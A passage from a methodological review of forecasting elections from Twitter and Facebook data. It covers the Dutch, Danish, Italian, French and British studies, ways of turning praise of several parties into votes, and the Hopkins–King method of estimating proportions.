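Using a single day as the starting point may explain part of it. T₁ depended on what people were discussing on one Wednesday, and for 50Plus it came from only 17 tweets. A longer starting period might have given steadier ratios, but the method would still assume that a party gains votes in proportion to the attention it gains, whether from a successful debate or a scandal.

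Gayo-Avello seems to have misread this test in his meta-analysis. He reports a mean absolute error of 0.89 points for raw tweet counts in the Dutch election and concludes that simple counting beat the more complex method. An error of 8 seats across 12 parties and 75 seats works out to 0.89 points, so his figure probably comes from the estimate that used no real tweet counts. The raw mentions of 16 February were off by 20 seats, or 2.2 points.

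### The researchers' own verdict

During the campaign, the Groningen group showed a regularly updated estimate on a website and on a screen in its canteen. In their talk *Twitter en Wetenschap*, given after the election, Bos and Tjong Kim Sang put that estimate's error in March at 16 seats, against 14 and 16 for the two pollsters, and concluded that Twitter could reliably replace survey-based forecasts. The 2012 paper does not explain how its 18-seat estimate relates to the one on the screen, so the 18-seat estimate cannot safely be called a forecast.

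After the equal-counts test, Tjong Kim Sang and Bos wrote, "We are not sure what conclusions to draw from this." They asked whether the poll weights were flawed, their evaluation was wrong, tweets were bad predictors, or the differences were due to chance, which they did not know how to test. A few lines later, they still concluded that they had shown how tweets can predict the result, with an error only 29% higher than the pollsters'. That comparison is correct but leaves out the estimate made without tweets, which was more accurate than both the polls and their own method. They were more candid in their workshop slides, where they admitted they were unsure whether the tweets had been useful.

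In his 2015 lecture, Tjong Kim Sang showed both estimates and called tweets "not useful for predicting elections, at least not this time". He said researchers should always compare a complex model with a simple baseline, such as his prediction without tweets. In *Vox populi*, a doctoral thesis on five Dutch national elections, Sanders (2023) found that tweets could give reasonable predictions for individual elections, but that no single model was as accurate as traditional polls across all five.

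## When one user writes about several parties

A user can praise several parties on Twitter, but most ballots allow a vote for only one. Even if a program judged the stance of every tweet correctly, researchers would still have to decide how to turn several signs of approval into one vote. Tjong Kim Sang and Bos kept one tweet per user, but this does not establish which of the praised parties the user prefers.

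The problem takes three forms:

- One tweet names several parties. Someone might write, "Labour has the better housing plan, but the Greens are right about trains." The Irish annotators dealt with such tweets by judging them separately for each party. Other researchers drop them.
- One user praises different parties in different tweets. Dropping tweets that name several parties does not help here, because each of this user's tweets names only one.
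- One user criticises several parties and praises none. The tweets suggest whom the user will not vote for, but not which of the remaining parties the user will choose, if any.

### Four users and four estimates

Suppose four people make up the whole electorate, all of them tweet, and a program reads every tweet correctly. Any error in the estimate must then come from how tweets are converted into votes.

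| User | Tweets, in order | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Praises A three times, then B twice | A |
| 2 | Praises B once | B |
| 3 | Praises A once, then C once | C |
| 4 | Criticises A | B |

Four ways of counting the same tweets give four different results:

| Rule | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every positive tweet is a vote | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Each user's first positive tweet is a vote | 67 | 33 | 0 | 27.8 |
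| Drop users who praise several parties | 0 | 100 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Split each user's vote by share of praise | 37 | 47 | 17 | 7.8 |
| Actual result | 25 | 50 | 25 | |

Of the eight positive tweets, four are about A, three about B and one about C. Counting each tweet as a vote is accurate only if people who praise more parties, or praise them more often, do not distort the totals. Here, five of the eight inferred votes come from User 1.

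Counting only each user's first positive tweet removes that imbalance, but it works only if people praise their favourite party first. Which tweet comes first also depends on when the researcher starts collecting. Counting each user's last positive tweet instead would give A 0%, B 67% and C 33%.

Dropping Users 1 and 3 leaves User 2 alone to represent everybody. This is safe only if people who praise a single party vote in the same proportions as people who praise several.

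Under the splitting rule, User 1 gives three fifths of a vote to A and two fifths to B, and User 3 gives half a vote each to A and C. The share for A is (0.6 + 0.5) / 3, or 37%. Real voters can't split their votes, but the totals can still be right if about 60% of the people who divide their praise like User 1 vote for A.

Splitting has the smallest error here only because of how these four people vote. If User 3 voted for A instead of C, the result would be 50% each for A and B, and counting every positive tweet would come closest. If User 4 then stayed at home, counting first tweets would be exactly right. If only Users 2 and 4 voted, dropping the other two would give the correct result, 100% for B. The tweets are the same in every case, so a researcher cannot tell from them which rule to use.

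### What criticism rules out

None of the four rules counts a vote from User 4, although User 4 is half of B's support. In a two-candidate race, a researcher could count the criticism of A as a vote for B, as in the formula for the US Senate races. But here User 4 might vote for B or C, and a Dutch voter who criticized one of the 11 parties in the Groningen search would still have ten to choose from.

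A researcher could divide User 4's vote equally between B and C. Combined with the splitting rule, this gives 27.5% for A, 47.5% for B and 25% for C, which is very close to the result. But equal division would work badly in a real election with large and small parties. In the Netherlands, a tweet against Geert Wilders's PVV would add as much to the Party for the Animals as to Labour.

Praise is also easier to interpret when there are only two choices. In *Consideration set models of electoral choice*, Oscarsson and Rosema (2019) describe voters as first narrowing the field to a few acceptable parties and then choosing one, as when a German considers the Social Democrats, the Greens and Die Linke and votes for the Social Democrats. With only two candidates there can be no shortlist, because a shortlist must include more than one candidate but not all of them. Oscarsson and Rosema suggest that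 researchers overlooked shortlists partly because so much work on voting dealt with American presidential elections.

If the German in the example tweets during the first stage, they may sincerely praise all three parties. A program would be right to classify those tweets as positive, but two of the three votes inferred from them would be wrong.

### How many parties voters would consider

Shortlists of this kind are common. Oskarson, Oscarsson and Boije (2015), in *Consideration Sets for Party Choice*, asked panels of Swedes before the 2014 election which party or parties they were considering. About two thirds named more than one, and this share hardly changed during the campaign. Politically interested people were overrepresented, so the figure may not hold for all Swedes. But people who tweet about politics are probably interested in it too, so the panel is more relevant here than it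 would be to an ordinary opinion poll.

Surveys can also measure how strongly a voter is drawn to each party. In "propensity to vote" questions, people rate how likely they are ever to vote for each one. These ratings can show that two parties are almost equally attractive to a voter, unlike an answer that names only the party they will choose this time.

Wagner and Krause (2021), in *Putting electoral competition where it belongs*, combine these ratings into a measure of how open a person is to different parties. With ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, it is:

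availability = Σ (1 − (√rating of favourite − √rating of other party))

The sum covers every party except the favourite. Suppose a voter rates four parties at 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0. The second party contributes 0.95, the third 0.63 and the fourth nothing, for a total of 1.58. A voter who gave one party 1 and all the others 0 would score 0.

Wagner and Krause applied the measure to surveys from 12 European countries between 1989 and 2014. The averages for France in 1999 and the Netherlands in 2014 were almost the same, at about 3.5. (The measure adds up partial attractions, so this does not mean that people were considering three and a half parties.) Yet only about 15% of the French intended to change party from one election to the next, compared with 40% of the Dutch. Many people who vote for the same party every time are therefore open to others, although this cannot be seen in their votes.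 It might be seen in their tweets, and a researcher who counted each friendly tweet as a vote would then record wavering that did not affect how they voted.

In the German states of Hamburg and Bremen, people have several votes and may give them all to one party or spread them across parties. Bowler, McElroy and Müller found in *Voter preferences and party loyalty under cumulative voting* that many voters there liked more than one party, but most still gave all their votes to one. Those who split their votes usually chose parties from the same political family, or parties that had governed together nationally.

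So most people in these surveys had a favourite party even when they liked others. This supports giving each user's whole vote to the party they praise most, provided the tweets show which party is the favourite. If they do not, splitting the vote at least records the uncertainty.

### Voting for a party other than the favourite

Even a researcher who correctly identified every user's favourite party would get some votes wrong. Oskarson and colleagues warn that liking a party is not the same as considering a vote for it, because people also think about possible coalitions, their party's chances and whichever issue matters most at the time.

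Coalitions can lead people to vote for a smaller partner of the party they prefer. In German federal elections, a party normally needs 5% of the vote to win seats allocated by proportional representation. A Christian Democrat supporter who has praised only that party on Twitter might vote for the liberal FDP to keep a future ally in parliament. Bowler and colleagues call this "threshold insurance" and note that researchers disagree about how common it is. Some have found it only among a small group of well-informed voters, so it is unlikely to explain errors of ten points, but it could still matter for a party close to the threshold.

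In elections where only the leading candidate in each district wins, people may vote tactically to stop the party they like least. Before the 2012 election in the Canadian province of Alberta, the governing Progressive Conservatives (PC) faced a strong challenge from the Wildrose party, further to the right. A widely discussed online video, "I never thought I'd vote PC", urged people to vote tactically against Wildrose. *Predicting Political Preference of Twitter Users*, by Makazhanov and Rafiei, quotes someone who had "just voted PC lesser of two evils" and felt the need to shower. The tweet declares a vote for the Conservatives in negative words, so neither the positive-tweet rule nor the non-negative rule would count it for them.

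### How often the most-praised party gets the vote

The Twitter studies described so far do not report how many users praised more than one party, but a Danish study of Facebook offers a close substitute. For *Parsimonious data* (2017), Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues asked a sample of Danes how they would vote and, with their consent, matched the answers to their "likes" on posts by parties and politicians over two years. Nine parties had seats in parliament.

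A user who has liked only one post has given all their likes to one party, so a fair measure of divided approval has to leave out the least active users. Of the 468 respondents with at least seven likes, 140 (30%) gave no party half or more of their likes. Only 97 (21%) gave 90% or more to a single party.

The researchers then predicted that each person would vote for the party they had liked most. This was right for 64% of the 468. It was right for 93% of the 97 most one-sided users, but reaching that accuracy meant leaving out almost four fifths of the people. Kristensen and colleagues publish the accuracy for everyone above a given level of one-sidedness. Subtracting one group from the next gives approximate figures for the people in between:

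| Share of likes given to the most-liked party | Users | Intended to vote for that party (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 140 | 32 |
| 50% to under 70% | 131 | 65 |
| 70% to under 80% | 44 | 68 |
| 80% to under 90% | 56 | 88 |
| 90% or more | 97 | 93 |

The percentages in the last column are close to those in the first. For example, a person who gave a party about 60% of their likes had roughly a 60% chance of intending to vote for it. Splitting votes gives correct totals when these percentages match, so these data support the splitting rule better than the invented example could. The support is limited because the table covers only each person's most-liked party and some of the groups are small. A like is also a clearer sign of approval than a tweet that a program has labelled positive.

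A model based only on each respondent's latest like predicted the right party for 43.9% of the 659 people with any political likes, compared with 60.9% for a model that used all their likes. The first-tweet rule has the same weakness, since it ignores most of what an active user has written.

Most of the mistakes were between similar parties. Among people with at least seven likes, the researchers' best model based on likes alone predicted the correct party for 70.8% and the correct side, left or right, for 96%. Oscarsson and Rosema also report that voters who hesitate between parties usually hesitate between ideologically similar ones. Users who praise several parties may therefore make the estimated shares of individual parties unreliable but have little effect on the estimated split between left and right.

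### Warmer words for one's own party

Tweets from the British election of 6 May 2010 show a similar but weaker preference. In *What's in Twitter, I know what parties are popular*, Boutet, Kim and Yoneki (2013) measured how people wrote about their own party and its rivals. They assigned users to parties mainly by whom those users retweeted, starting from people who had stated a party in their profile. LIWC, the word-counting program from the Munich study, gave the percentages of positive and negative words in each tweet. The researchers expressed both in standard deviations from the average across users and subtracted the negative score from the positive one.

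| Users' party | Tweets about Labour | Tweets about the Liberal Democrats | Tweets about the Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 2.26 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Liberal Democrats | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Conservatives | −0.09 | 0.10 | 1.22 |

A score of 0 means average wording, which may be positive or negative. Supporters of every party used clearly warmer words about their own side. Their wording about rival parties was not especially hostile, and five of the six scores for rivals are slightly above average. Comparing a user's tone across parties should therefore reveal more about their preference than checking whether any one tweet is positive.

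Boutet and colleagues tried this on the 1,161 users who had stated their party. Matching each user to the party they wrote about most warmly was right for 67%, while matching them to the party they mentioned most was right for 62%. Because 633 of these users supported Labour, guessing Labour every time would have been right for 55%. Tone helped, but it still gave the wrong party for a third of people who had announced their allegiance. Many described themselves as activists or councillors, and ordinary voters are probably harder to classify. The collection period, 5 to 12 May, also fell mostly after the vote.

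Mentions became much more useful when the researchers took account of their timing. They first gave each party a probability of one third for every user. Every 15 hours, they multiplied each probability by the party's share of the user's new party mentions, then rescaled the three to add up to 1. If 60% of a user's mentions in each of ten periods are of party A and 40% are of party B, A ends up with a probability of about 98%, since (0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ is about 58. With ten updates, the method was right for 86% of users. A burst of tweets about a rival on one evening affected only one period, so steady attention counted for more, which may have helped.

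### Checking against declared votes in Alberta

Makazhanov and Rafiei also based their predictions for Alberta on how users divided their attention among four parties. For each party, they compiled a list of typical terms, including its candidates' names, and counted each user's tweets containing any of those terms. They then calculated each party's share, so a user with six tweets about one party and 14 about another would score 0.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second.

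They trained their program on the parties' own candidates, whose loyalties were known. The share of tweets about a party was the most informative of the 51 features, and it separated candidates' own parties from their rivals far better than the raw number of tweets did. Candidates also used more opinion words, both positive and negative, about their own party, so the share of tweets about a party was a better guide to loyalty than the tone of those tweets.

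To test the program on voters, Makazhanov and Rafiei looked for people who had tweeted how they voted, and found 99. Fourteen of them had written nothing during the campaign that matched the terms for the party they voted for, so counting tweets about that party could not have predicted their votes. The researchers left these 14 out and tested the program on 75 users. They do not explain why the number was 75 rather than 85.

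For these 75 people, the program did better than adding up the sentiment scores of each user's tweets about each party. The comparison used a measure that combines how many of a party's voters the program found with how often it was right when it named the party. But these people had written an average of 162 party-related tweets each, compared with 13 for all the personal accounts in the collection. Nearly half of those accounts had written no more than two, which is too little text to distinguish a person hesitating between three parties from a loyal supporter of one.

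A study of the 2012 US Republican presidential primaries inferred each user's vote from their positive and negative tweets about several candidates. *Using Social Media To Predict the Future*, a review by Phillips, Dowling and colleagues (2017), reports that the study's predictions for most groups of users were barely more than 50% accurate. Accuracy for the best group, right-leaning Republicans, averaged 67.5%. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so a voter may well like several of them.

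### What researchers discard

Researchers often leave out ambiguous users rather than divide their votes. For Argentina's 2019 election, *Evolution of the political opinion landscape during electoral periods* (2020) counts a user as a party's supporter only if at least 75% of the user's retweets of candidates went to that party's candidates. It leaves out users with more mixed retweets when it compares the opinions of the parties' supporters. This is reasonable for describing committed supporters but would be risky for estimating vote shares. In the Danish data, the same threshold would remove about three fifths of the people with at least seven likes.

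The loss would not matter if it affected every party equally. Let v(p) be party p's share of the vote and e(p) the fraction of its voters who praise only that party. If everybody who praises a single party votes for it, the estimate after dropping the others is:

estimated share of p = v(p) × e(p) / Σ (v × e)

Suppose A wins 40% of the vote, B 20% and C 40%, and that 20% of A's voters, 60% of B's and 30% of C's praise only their own party. These single-party voters make up 8%, 12% and 12% of all voters, so an estimate that counts only them gives A 25% and B and C 37.5% each. It overestimates the party whose voters are most likely to praise it alone, in this case B.

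Dropping only the tweets that name several parties is less drastic and more common. It raised the error in the Dutch Senate estimate from 21 seats to 29. A forecast of the 2015 British election also excluded tweets that contained two of its search terms. *A Bi-level assessment of Twitter in predicting the results of an election*, which covers the Delhi election of 8 February 2020, dropped 31% of its tweets this way. The main contenders were the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), which governed the city, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governed India, and Congress. Over 48 days, users in Delhi posted 91,700 tweets that named at least one of the three parties, of which 62,978 named exactly one.

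The BJP had the most mentions both before and after the filtering, but the AAP won 62 of the 70 seats, the BJP eight and Congress none. Seats exaggerate the winner's lead in votes, because only the leading candidate in each district is elected. Different ways of counting attention also put different parties ahead. The most common party hashtag was "DelhiWithBJP", but the two most mentioned accounts belonged to the AAP and its leader, Arvind Kejriwal.

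The researchers measured sentiment only in the tweets that named one party, again with LIWC. They averaged the proportions of positive and negative words in each party's tweets rather than counting positive tweets as votes. Over the whole period, tweets about the BJP had the highest proportions of both positive and negative words. The BJP also led on positive words in every shorter period they examined except the last three days, when Congress led. Removing tweets about several parties had made it clearer which party the words referred to, but the party with the highest overall proportion of positive words still did not win.

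Negative words matched the outcome better. Tweets about the AAP had the lowest proportion of them in the last week and in the last two weeks. The researchers concluded that a lack of negative sentiment indicated victory better than positive sentiment did. This result is weak evidence for a general rule because they found the pattern after the election, in one contest among three parties and in two of several periods. In the Dutch elections, by contrast, parties with a higher percentage of negative tweets tended to win more votes.

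## Italy, France and the United States 2012: counting stated intentions to vote

Four Italian political scientists and statisticians made probably the strongest case for estimating votes from tweets. In *Every tweet counts?*, Ceron, Curini and colleagues (2012) estimated the proportion of tweets supporting each candidate without classifying individual tweets. In later work, they also required more than a positive tone to count a tweet as a vote.

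The four researchers, from the universities of Milan and Insubria, thought tweets had some advantages over polls. People tweet without being asked, so no interviewer's question influences what they say, and researchers can follow opinion from day to day. Polls, like tweets, also miss some voters, because many people refuse to answer.

### Estimating proportions without labelling every tweet

The method comes from Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*. They pointed out that computer scientists usually want to classify each document correctly, while social scientists want to know what proportion of documents falls into each category. King uses spam as an example in his slides, *Content Analysis*. A spam filter has to classify every message, but a researcher may only want to know what proportion of email is spam.

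Adding up individual labels gives the right proportion if every label is correct. If some are wrong, a more accurate program can give a worse estimate of the proportion. Suppose 90 of 100 tweets support A and 10 support B. A program that labels them all as support for A is right 90 times but puts A's share at 100%. A program that mislabels eight tweets from each side is right 84 times but puts A's share at the correct 90%, because the errors cancel out.

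Ceron and colleagues avoided individual labels as follows:

1. They collected tweets containing the names of the parties or leaders.
2. People read a small part of the collection and recorded the opinion in each tweet.
3. A program calculated how often different combinations of words occurred in the hand-coded tweets for each opinion.
4. It then counted the same combinations in the whole collection.
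5. Finally, it calculated which mix of opinions would produce those counts.

If S stands for the words in a tweet and D for the opinion, the last step solves this equation for P(D), the share of each opinion:

P(S) = P(S|D) × P(D)

P(S) is how often each combination of words occurs in the whole collection, and P(S|D) is how often it occurs among tweets with a given opinion. The program can count P(S) directly and takes P(S|D) from the hand-coded tweets.

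A single word is enough to show how this works. Suppose "change" appears in 60% of the hand-coded tweets that support A, in 20% of those that support B, and in 50% of the whole collection. If p is A's share:

0.50 = 0.60 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 0.75. A program that labelled every tweet containing "change" as support for A, and all others as support for B, would have estimated A's support at 50%. The real method uses many words, including some unrelated to politics, and can handle more than two opinions.

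The hand-coded tweets do not have to be a representative sample. Half of them could support A even though three quarters of the collection does. But each candidate's supporters must use words the same way in the hand-coded tweets as in the rest. Suppose a debate makes "change" a slogan, and the word now appears in 70% of the tweets supporting A instead of 60%. It would then occur in 57.5% of the collection, and the old equation would put A at 94%, although A's true share was still 75%.

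In *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (2022), Jerzak, King and Strezhnev name this kind of change in language as one of two weaknesses of the original method. The other arises when people with different opinions write too similarly. If "change" appeared in 60% of one side's tweets and 55% of the other's, an error of one percentage point in the word's overall frequency would move the estimate by 20 percentage points.

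Error rates found in a set of examples may not hold for the rest of the data if the two differ. In the American data from 2008, correcting Gayo-Avello's estimate for Missouri with the error rates found among users who had declared their votes would give Obama an impossible 129%, so those rates cannot have held for the Missouri sample.

Crimson Hexagon, whose software the group used for its Italian data, estimated the method's expected error at around 3%. In the group's tests, the error fell to 1.5% with 500 hand-coded documents. Both figures cover only how accurately the method measures opinions in the tweets. They do not account for people who tweet one thing and vote another, or for voters who do not tweet.

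Since no tweet receives a label, researchers also can't check an individual user's inferred vote against their declared vote. The equation doesn't give each person one vote, either.

### What counted as an intention to vote

The 2012 paper refers to voting intentions without defining them. For the Italian general election of February 2013, researchers using the same approach gave an explicit definition. They counted a tweet as an intention to vote only if it contained at least one of the following:

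- an explicit statement about intending to vote for a party or leader;
- a statement in favour of a party or leader, together with a hashtag connected to the election campaign;
- a statement against a party or leader, together with a hashtag connected to the campaign of a different party or leader.

They applied the same conditions to retweets. They reasoned that people who use a campaign hashtag publicly reveal their political position, and that a signal with a downside for the sender is more credible than a passing compliment.

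The invented tweets below show how this definition differs from the positive-tweet rule, assuming that a program judges the wording correctly.

| Tweet | Positive-tweet rule | Stated intention |
|---|---|---|
| "Great speech by the Greens tonight" | Greens | No vote |
| "Great speech by the Greens tonight #VoteGreen" | Greens | Greens |
| "Holding my nose and voting Conservative on Sunday" | No vote | Conservatives |
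| "The Conservatives have wrecked the railways" | No vote | No vote |
| "The Conservatives have wrecked the railways #VoteGreen" | No vote | Greens |

The definition excludes most casual praise and most news. It also improves on the formula from the US Senate races, which treated any attack on one candidate as a vote for the other. An attack now counts as a vote only if the hashtag shows whom the author supports, so the definition also works with more than two parties.

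Even when only stated intentions to vote are counted, a user who posts "#VoteGreen" on Monday and "#VoteLabour" on Tuesday counts as a supporter of both parties, and a party's press office can be counted as easily as a voter. People who use a campaign hashtag may also differ from the party's other supporters. Dutch tweets from 2011 give some reason to worry about this, because counting only those in which people stated their own vote produced a larger error than counting all mentions.

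The final estimate for the 2013 Italian election was close to the result, with a mean absolute error of 1.62 points. The researchers collected 7.8 million tweets between 16 January and 25 February. They issued the estimate on 25 February, the last day of voting, so it was not strictly a forecast. Their estimates also correlated strongly with the polls (0.87).

### Italian leaders in 2011

The first test in *Every tweet counts?* concerned popularity and required no inference about votes. Ceron and colleagues compared seven Italian party leaders' ratings in surveys by the polling institute ISPO with their popularity in about 32,000 tweets posted in the weeks before those surveys. They defined a leader's popularity on Twitter as the positive share of all positive and negative tweets. The survey rating was the percentage of respondents who gave the leader a positive score.

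| Leader | Survey rating minus Twitter rating (points) | Correlation | Surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silvio Berlusconi | 8.7 | 0.93 | 7 |
| Pier Luigi Bersani | 12.5 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Umberto Bossi | 2.6 | 0.54 | 6 |
| Pier Ferdinando Casini | 13.3 | −0.01 | 5 |
| Antonio Di Pietro | −4.1 | 0.11 | 6 |
| Gianfranco Fini | −2.3 | 0.01 | 7 |
| Nichi Vendola | 10.3 | 0.09 | 6 |

Tweets about most leaders were harsher than the surveys. Ceron and colleagues stressed that the two measures moved together for Berlusconi, Bersani and Bossi, the most visible leaders. But only Berlusconi's correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation above about 0.81 with six surveys or 0.75 with seven. For four of the seven leaders, tweets were practically unrelated to changes in the surveys.

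The mean absolute error between tweets and surveys was around 13 points in January 2011 and fell during the year, while the number of tweets in the week before a survey rose from 1,075 to 10,454. The researchers suggested that more people were discussing politics because an early election seemed possible, and that Twitter therefore reflected general opinion better, though they called this conclusion speculative. Excluding an unusual April survey that covered only two leaders, the average error over the period was still just under eight points.

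### France 2012

In the second round of the French presidential election on 6 May 2012, the Socialist François Hollande faced President Nicolas Sarkozy. Ceron and colleagues analysed 244,000 tweets from 27 April to 5 May and estimated Hollande's share of the vote at 54.9%. He won 51.6%, 3.3 points less. The last published polls had him between 52% and 53.5%, and a forecasting model by political scientists put him at 53.2%. All of these estimates were too high, and the one from tweets was the furthest off. An estimate of 50% for each candidate would have been off by 1.6 points.

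The researchers wrote that they had predicted the winner even allowing for the method's maximum error. That is true, since subtracting three points still leaves Hollande ahead. But the three-point margin covers only errors in reading the tweets, and the actual result fell just outside it.

The researchers also estimated support day by day and linked the changes to the news. Hollande's share peaked on 28 April, when Sarkozy was facing allegations that the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi had financed his 2007 campaign. It rose again after the television debate of 2 May. About two thirds of that day's 66,200 tweets were comments on the debate, so the sample had changed as well as the opinions in it. On the last day the centrist François Bayrou endorsed Hollande, and Hollande's lead shrank. The researchers suggested that the endorsement had driven moderates towards Sarkozy. That may be true, but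 they would presumably have used the endorsement to explain a larger lead too.

The first round of the legislative election, on 10 June, was harder to predict because many parties competed. From 79,300 tweets posted in the last week, the group estimated the parties' national vote shares with an MAE of 2.38 points. Polls from the same week had an average error of 1.23 points, and even the least accurate poll had a smaller error than the tweet-based estimate, at 1.93 points.

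The estimate was too high for the far left and too low for the far-right National Front. Ceron and colleagues suggested that left-wing voters may have been more common on Twitter, and that National Front supporters may have been rarer there or less willing to declare themselves. They also suggested that some users may have sincerely backed a far-left party online and then voted tactically for a larger one. In that case, the error could have come from treating tweets as votes, even if the sample was sound.

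The group noted that tactical voting makes no sense when only two candidates remain, and thought this might explain why its presidential estimate was slightly better than its legislative one. But the presidential estimate had the higher MAE (3.3 points against 2.4), although averaging over many parties tends to make the error look smaller.

The researchers made separate estimates for 13 cities outside Paris and compared them with results in 46 local districts to find out when tweet-based estimates are accurate. The local errors ranged from 2.7 to 8.2 points, much larger than the national error. The error was about a quarter of a point lower for each additional 1,000 tweets and 1.2 points higher for each additional ten points of abstention.

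The effect of collecting more tweets also depended on the abstention rate. According to the group's equation, 1,000 more tweets reduced the error by about 0.7 points where 40% of voters abstained, but increased it by about the same amount where 55% did. The effect reversed at an abstention rate of about 48%. The researchers' plausible explanation is that where many people stay at home, a larger collection contains more opinions that never become votes. But the number of tweets varied only between 13 cities, so the 46 districts provide less evidence than 46 independent observations would.

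Although the paper calls the French estimates predictions, it does not report that anyone published them before the votes.

### The American election and the Italian primaries

*Using sentiment analysis to monitor electoral campaigns* (Ceron, Curini and Iacus, 2015) applied the method to the 2012 US presidential election and to the primary in which the Italian centre-left chose its candidate for prime minister. It concluded that Twitter had a "remarkable ability" to forecast results as well as to track a campaign in progress. Curini's conference paper *To What Extent Sentiment Analysis of Social Media is able to Forecast Electoral Results?*, which also covered France, reported that some estimates were more accurate than surveys. As neither French estimate beat the polls, the more accurate estimates must have been American or Italian.

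Predicting the winner was not difficult in the United States, where Obama was the incumbent, and other researchers also did so. *Twitter Predicting the 2012 US Presidential Election?* analysed 508,000 tweets and showed Obama ahead from seven weeks before the vote.

The tone of tweets also favoured Obama, but it would have been a poor estimate of vote shares. The Pew Research Center found that neither he nor his Republican opponent, Mitt Romney, had a week with more positive than negative comment across Twitter, Facebook and blogs. From early September to 21 October, between 13% and 19% of the Twitter conversation about Romney was positive in any week. Romney lost the election even though the last week of the campaign was by far his best on Twitter since early September, with 32% of the conversation about him positive and 45% negative.

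The Italian primary showed more clearly that attention differs from support. Bersani, the leader of the Democratic Party, competed with Matteo Renzi, the young mayor of Florence, and three other candidates. In an article for an Oxford politics blog, Ceron, Curini and Iacus report that about 73,000 tweets mentioned Renzi in November 2012 and 26,000 mentioned Bersani. Renzi therefore had 74% of the two men's combined mentions. He lost the first round by about ten points and the two-man run-off by more than 20, with under 40% of the vote. The mention count overstated his run-off share by more than 30 points.

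This mistake had not appeared in the polls. Three days before the first round on 25 November, *Sondaggio Cise sulle Primarie, Bersani in vantaggio* (Emanuele and Maggini, 2012) reported that Bersani led in a survey of 1,524 Italians. The news site Blitz quotidiano gave poll figures of 41% for Bersani, 27% for Renzi and 15% for Vendola.

Before the run-off, Cream, a commercial monitoring service outside the Milan group, examined online comments about the two remaining candidates. Blitz quotidiano reported that Renzi attracted more comments, but those about Bersani were more favourable and contained far fewer insults. Bersani won, so the tone of the comments was a better guide to the result than their number.

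A year later, Ceron and his colleagues heard a conference speaker say that Giuseppe Civati had won the Democratic Party's leadership primary, "at least on Twitter", because everyone the speaker followed supported him. The group analysed almost 600,000 tweets from the last three weeks before the vote and found that Civati had the least declared support of the three candidates. He also came third in the primary. The speaker had mistaken a like-minded group for Twitter users as a whole, who can themselves differ from the electorate.

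### Does the method matter?

The group argued that earlier failures were mainly due to crude methods. In *Using social media to forecast electoral results* (2013), Ceron, Curini and Iacus compared 80 estimates, including their own, and called the choice of method crucial. They later extended the comparison to 219 estimates for 89 elections between 2008 and 2015. In the blog article, Ceron and colleagues report an average mean absolute error of more than seven points, compared with slightly less than two for polls of the same elections.

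The researchers' own type of method, which uses hand-coded examples and estimates proportions directly, was associated with an error 3.7 points lower than counts of mentions, followers or likes, and 2.6 points lower than sentiment analysis based on word lists. Word lists did not reliably improve on counting, which is consistent with the weak results from Massachusetts. The social media estimates were also more accurate under proportional representation, where people have less reason to vote tactically.

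A gain of 3.7 points is large, but it would not normally make such an estimate as accurate as the polls. If counting mentions is eight points off, the better method would still be about four points off. The comparison also can't show what caused the gain, because researchers used different methods in different elections and did not choose them at random. A team that hand-codes tweets may also choose better search terms or know the country better. To isolate the method's effect, several teams would have to apply it and the alternatives to the same tweets, and fix their rules before the election result was known.

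The researchers also had a stake in the outcome, since they were affiliated with Voices from the Blogs, a social media analysis venture that supplied the tweets for France. In an independent comparison of 74 published studies, *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data* (2020), Skoric, Liu and Jaidka found that accuracy varied greatly and that predictions were, on average, less accurate than established benchmarks. This does not contradict the claim that one method is better than the others, but it shows that the field as a whole was still far from replacing polls.

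Phillips and colleagues considered true replication in this field nearly impossible because of restrictions on sharing social media data. Ceron and colleagues offered their scripts and data on request, which made their work easier to check than most. But anyone starting afresh would have to hand-code new tweets, and a different reading of what counts as support would change the estimate.

The most obvious objection to the method is that Twitter users do not resemble voters. In *Every tweet counts?*, Ceron and colleagues suggested that this might not matter, because politically active users might influence other people or anticipate their opinions, and the wider population would later come to share the preferences seen on Twitter. If so, changes on Twitter should appear before the same changes in the polls. The 2012 paper did not test this, and it left open whether Twitter was leading public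 opinion or coming to resemble it as more people joined.

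## United Kingdom 2015: a forecast published before the vote

Five researchers at the universities of Cardiff and Manchester announced their forecast for Britain on 27 March 2015, six weeks before the general election of 7 May, whereas the Milan group issued its estimate for Italy on the last day of voting. Cardiff University's *Twitter helps predict hung parliament* (2015) lists the Cardiff and Manchester forecast with those of other academic teams, none of which used Twitter. All twelve teams expected a hung parliament, in which no party has the 326 seats needed for a majority, but the Conservatives won 330.

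*140 Characters to Victory?*, posted online the day before the vote, describes the researchers' method. Their central assumption was that positive tweets naming a party or its leader "can be treated as vote intentions". They used 13,899,073 tweets from November 2014 to March 2015.

### Tweets with two search terms

The researchers dropped every tweet that contained two of their search terms. They gave the example of a Labour voter who dislikes David Cameron, the Conservative prime minister. Such a person might write, "Voting Labour because I can't stand Cameron," and the program would give Labour and Cameron the same score.

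Dropping the tweet avoids mislabelling it but also discards an explicit statement of how someone will vote. Applied literally, the rule would also remove "Miliband is the best leader Labour has had", even though Ed Miliband led Labour and both names indicate the same vote.

### What a score of −1 means

The researchers used SentiStrength, a program that gives each text separate scores for positive and negative emotion. They set their cut-off at −1, which excludes mildly negative tweets, because SentiStrength's home page defines −1 as "not negative" and −5 as extremely negative. *Sentiment Strength Detection in Short Informal Text*, the 2010 paper by Thelwall, Buckley and colleagues that introduced the program, likewise defines the lowest point on the negative scale as "no negative emotion".

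So despite the reference to positive tweets, this is a non-negative rule, like the Dutch one of 2011.

The positive scale also runs from 1, which means "no positive emotion or energy", to 5. The researchers added up scores instead of counting tweets. If they added the positive scores as the program reports them, a neutral tweet would add 1 to the total and the most enthusiastic kind would add 5. The invented tweets below illustrate this using the rules published in 2010, which later versions of the program may have changed.

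| Tweet | Positive score | Negative score | Added to the party's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clegg is speaking in Leeds tonight" | 1 | −1 | 1 |
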